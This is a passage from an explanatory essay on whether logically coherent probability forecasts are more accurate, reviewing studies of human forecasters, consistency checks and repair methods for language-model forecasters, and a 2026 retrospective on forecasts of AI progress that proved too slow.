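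A student's coherence on other topics predicted accuracy much less well. Weighting answers by it improved accuracy slightly and unevenly when the related statements were far apart, and almost not at all when they were together. In this experiment, coherence mostly reflected knowledge of a particular topic rather than generally good judgement.

Collins and colleagues also found that weighting people by coherence can favor uninformative answers. In data from a different task, where 2,858 people had to work out probabilities about two species of turtle, weighting reduced the error by up to 38%. But four people had answered 50% to everything, which is coherent, so a method that strongly favored coherence gave them a lot of weight. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so adding people eventually made the weighted average slightly worse.

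Neither task is much like forecasting AI. The first person to walk on the moon was a known fact, and participants could calculate the answer to the turtle problem. Nobody knows yet when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, so coherent dates are a weaker sign that a forecaster is knowledgeable.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, tested ways of repairing forecasts on nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made about the 2008 US presidential election. The repaired estimates were more accurate when people who seemed credible got more weight than when everyone got equal weight. But an election is a much easier case than AI timelines, because it happens on a known date and resembles earlier elections.

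### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of related questions, so researchers can test them far more thoroughly than they can test people. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 answered 380 forecasting questions in several versions. For one check, which resembles reading along a row of the table, the researchers asked about quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the 100-metre world record, in five different years between 2025 and 2040.

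| Check | Serious failures, GPT-3.5-turbo | Serious failures, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities move in only one direction | 42% | 16% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 53% | 11% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 31% | 13% |
| Conditional and overall probabilities agree | 69% | 59% |

The newer model did better on everything, but only slightly better on conditional probabilities. Fixing one kind of failure didn't fix the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, serious failures on opposites fell from 11% to 3%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 13% to 17%.

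Paleka and colleagues then asked whether more consistent AI forecasters are more accurate. They ran ten consistency checks on a range of systems and compared the results with the systems' Brier scores, a measure of forecast error. On questions from prediction platforms, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.62 or 0.85, depending on how they measured inconsistency. On questions they generated from news articles, it was 0.49 or 0.66.

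Some checks tracked forecasting error much more closely than others. The simple order check, that an event can't be more likely than something it implies, had a correlation with error of about 0.5 on the platform questions and 0.2 to 0.3 on the news questions. For a check on conditional probabilities, the correlations were about 0.9 and 0.7. If the same is true of AI timelines, checking the probability of B given A may be a better test of a forecaster's quality than checking the order of the dates. But Paleka and colleagues tested few systems, and they point out that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that consistency causes accuracy.

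Paleka and colleagues tested whether repairing inconsistent forecasts improves accuracy, using a program that asked a model extra, related questions and adjusted its answers to fit together. The adjusted answers were more consistent on the checks that the program used, but they weren't reliably more accurate. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees a better total over all the related questions. The researchers cared about the original questions, and a good answer to one of those can get worse when the program averages it with a bad answer.

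The evidence on newer models is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle nested and mutually exclusive questions correctly. But in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), all 15 models were incoherent to some degree when they estimated the chances of different stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, which made it hard for a model to keep its answers consistent.

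They measured incoherence by the profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. For the 40% and 50% pair, a trader could make at least 10 cents on two one-dollar tickets, or 5 cents per dollar. The nearest coherent pair also differs from each forecast by 5 points. Andrews and Sarkar show that these two measures always agree if distance is defined as the largest change to any single forecast.

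The most coherent model lost about 0.2 cents per dollar and the least coherent about 20 cents. Brier scores varied much less, with all 15 models between 0.197 and 0.216. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the difference in coherence between two models was a very poor guide to how much more accurate one was than the other.

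Andrews and Sarkar almost eliminated incoherence in one model by asking it about all 14 possible events at once, but they tested only that model this way. Asking people about all the AI milestones together should also make their forecasts more coherent, but that coherence would be weaker evidence of their knowledge, as in the moon-landing experiment. Someone running a survey might first ask about the milestones separately to find out whom to trust, then ask each person for a joint forecast to publish.

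An inconsistency can also show where to look for mistakes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models followed the rule for combining conditional probabilities into an overall one. Their coherence varied about 4.5-fold. When a model was persistently incoherent on an item, its answer tended to be further from the truth. Persistent incoherence was unrelated to how long the model had reasoned.

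Yuan and colleagues provide the best evidence on how to repair inconsistent forecasts. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast 1,587 questions, plus extra questions logically related to each one, then compared several ways of reconciling the answers. In their own method, a smaller model trained on earlier questions to be both accurate and consistent read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then produced new forecasts.

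| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in order violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53% |
| Nearest coherent forecast | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Moving to the nearest coherent forecast removed every violation but improved accuracy only a little. A language model without special training also removed every violation, but it made the forecasts less accurate. Yuan and colleagues' method left some violations in place but improved accuracy the most. When they hid the reasoning from their model, its accuracy gain fell to 2.7%, about the same as from moving to the nearest coherent forecast. The advantage therefore seems to come from reconsidering the reasons for the conflicting forecasts, which supports rethinking the numbers rather than averaging them.

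Part of the gain may come from having more forecasts, since averaging ten runs produced about two-thirds of the same gain. The questions were also about markets, economic data and current events, and they resolved within months. Nobody has shown that the same method improves dates for AI milestones years away.

### Coherent forecasts that were too slow

If a forecaster added ten years to every date in a coherent list of futures, the new forecast would pass the same checks. Collins and colleagues note that superforecasters do better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence, but in Todd's October 2026 comparison, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than any other group.

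Todd gives these examples, including two of Todd's own forecasts:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
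| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd also predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030. A rise from 32% to 97% over four years is consistent, but AI had almost reached 97% by September 2026.

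Not every error was in that direction. Todd's revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not have a large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Repairing inconsistencies would have done little to reduce errors of this size. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027. If a forecaster had given 9% to a milestone like that and 5% to something it strictly required, and both then happened, moving both forecasts to 7% would reduce the total squared error only from 1.7306 to 1.7298. The guaranteed gain from a repair is half the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so fixing a small contradiction can leave a large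 error almost unchanged.

Todd traces the slow forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On the kind of curve they follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. Either mistake could make a whole set of forecast dates too late without putting any out of order. Todd had corrected both by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.
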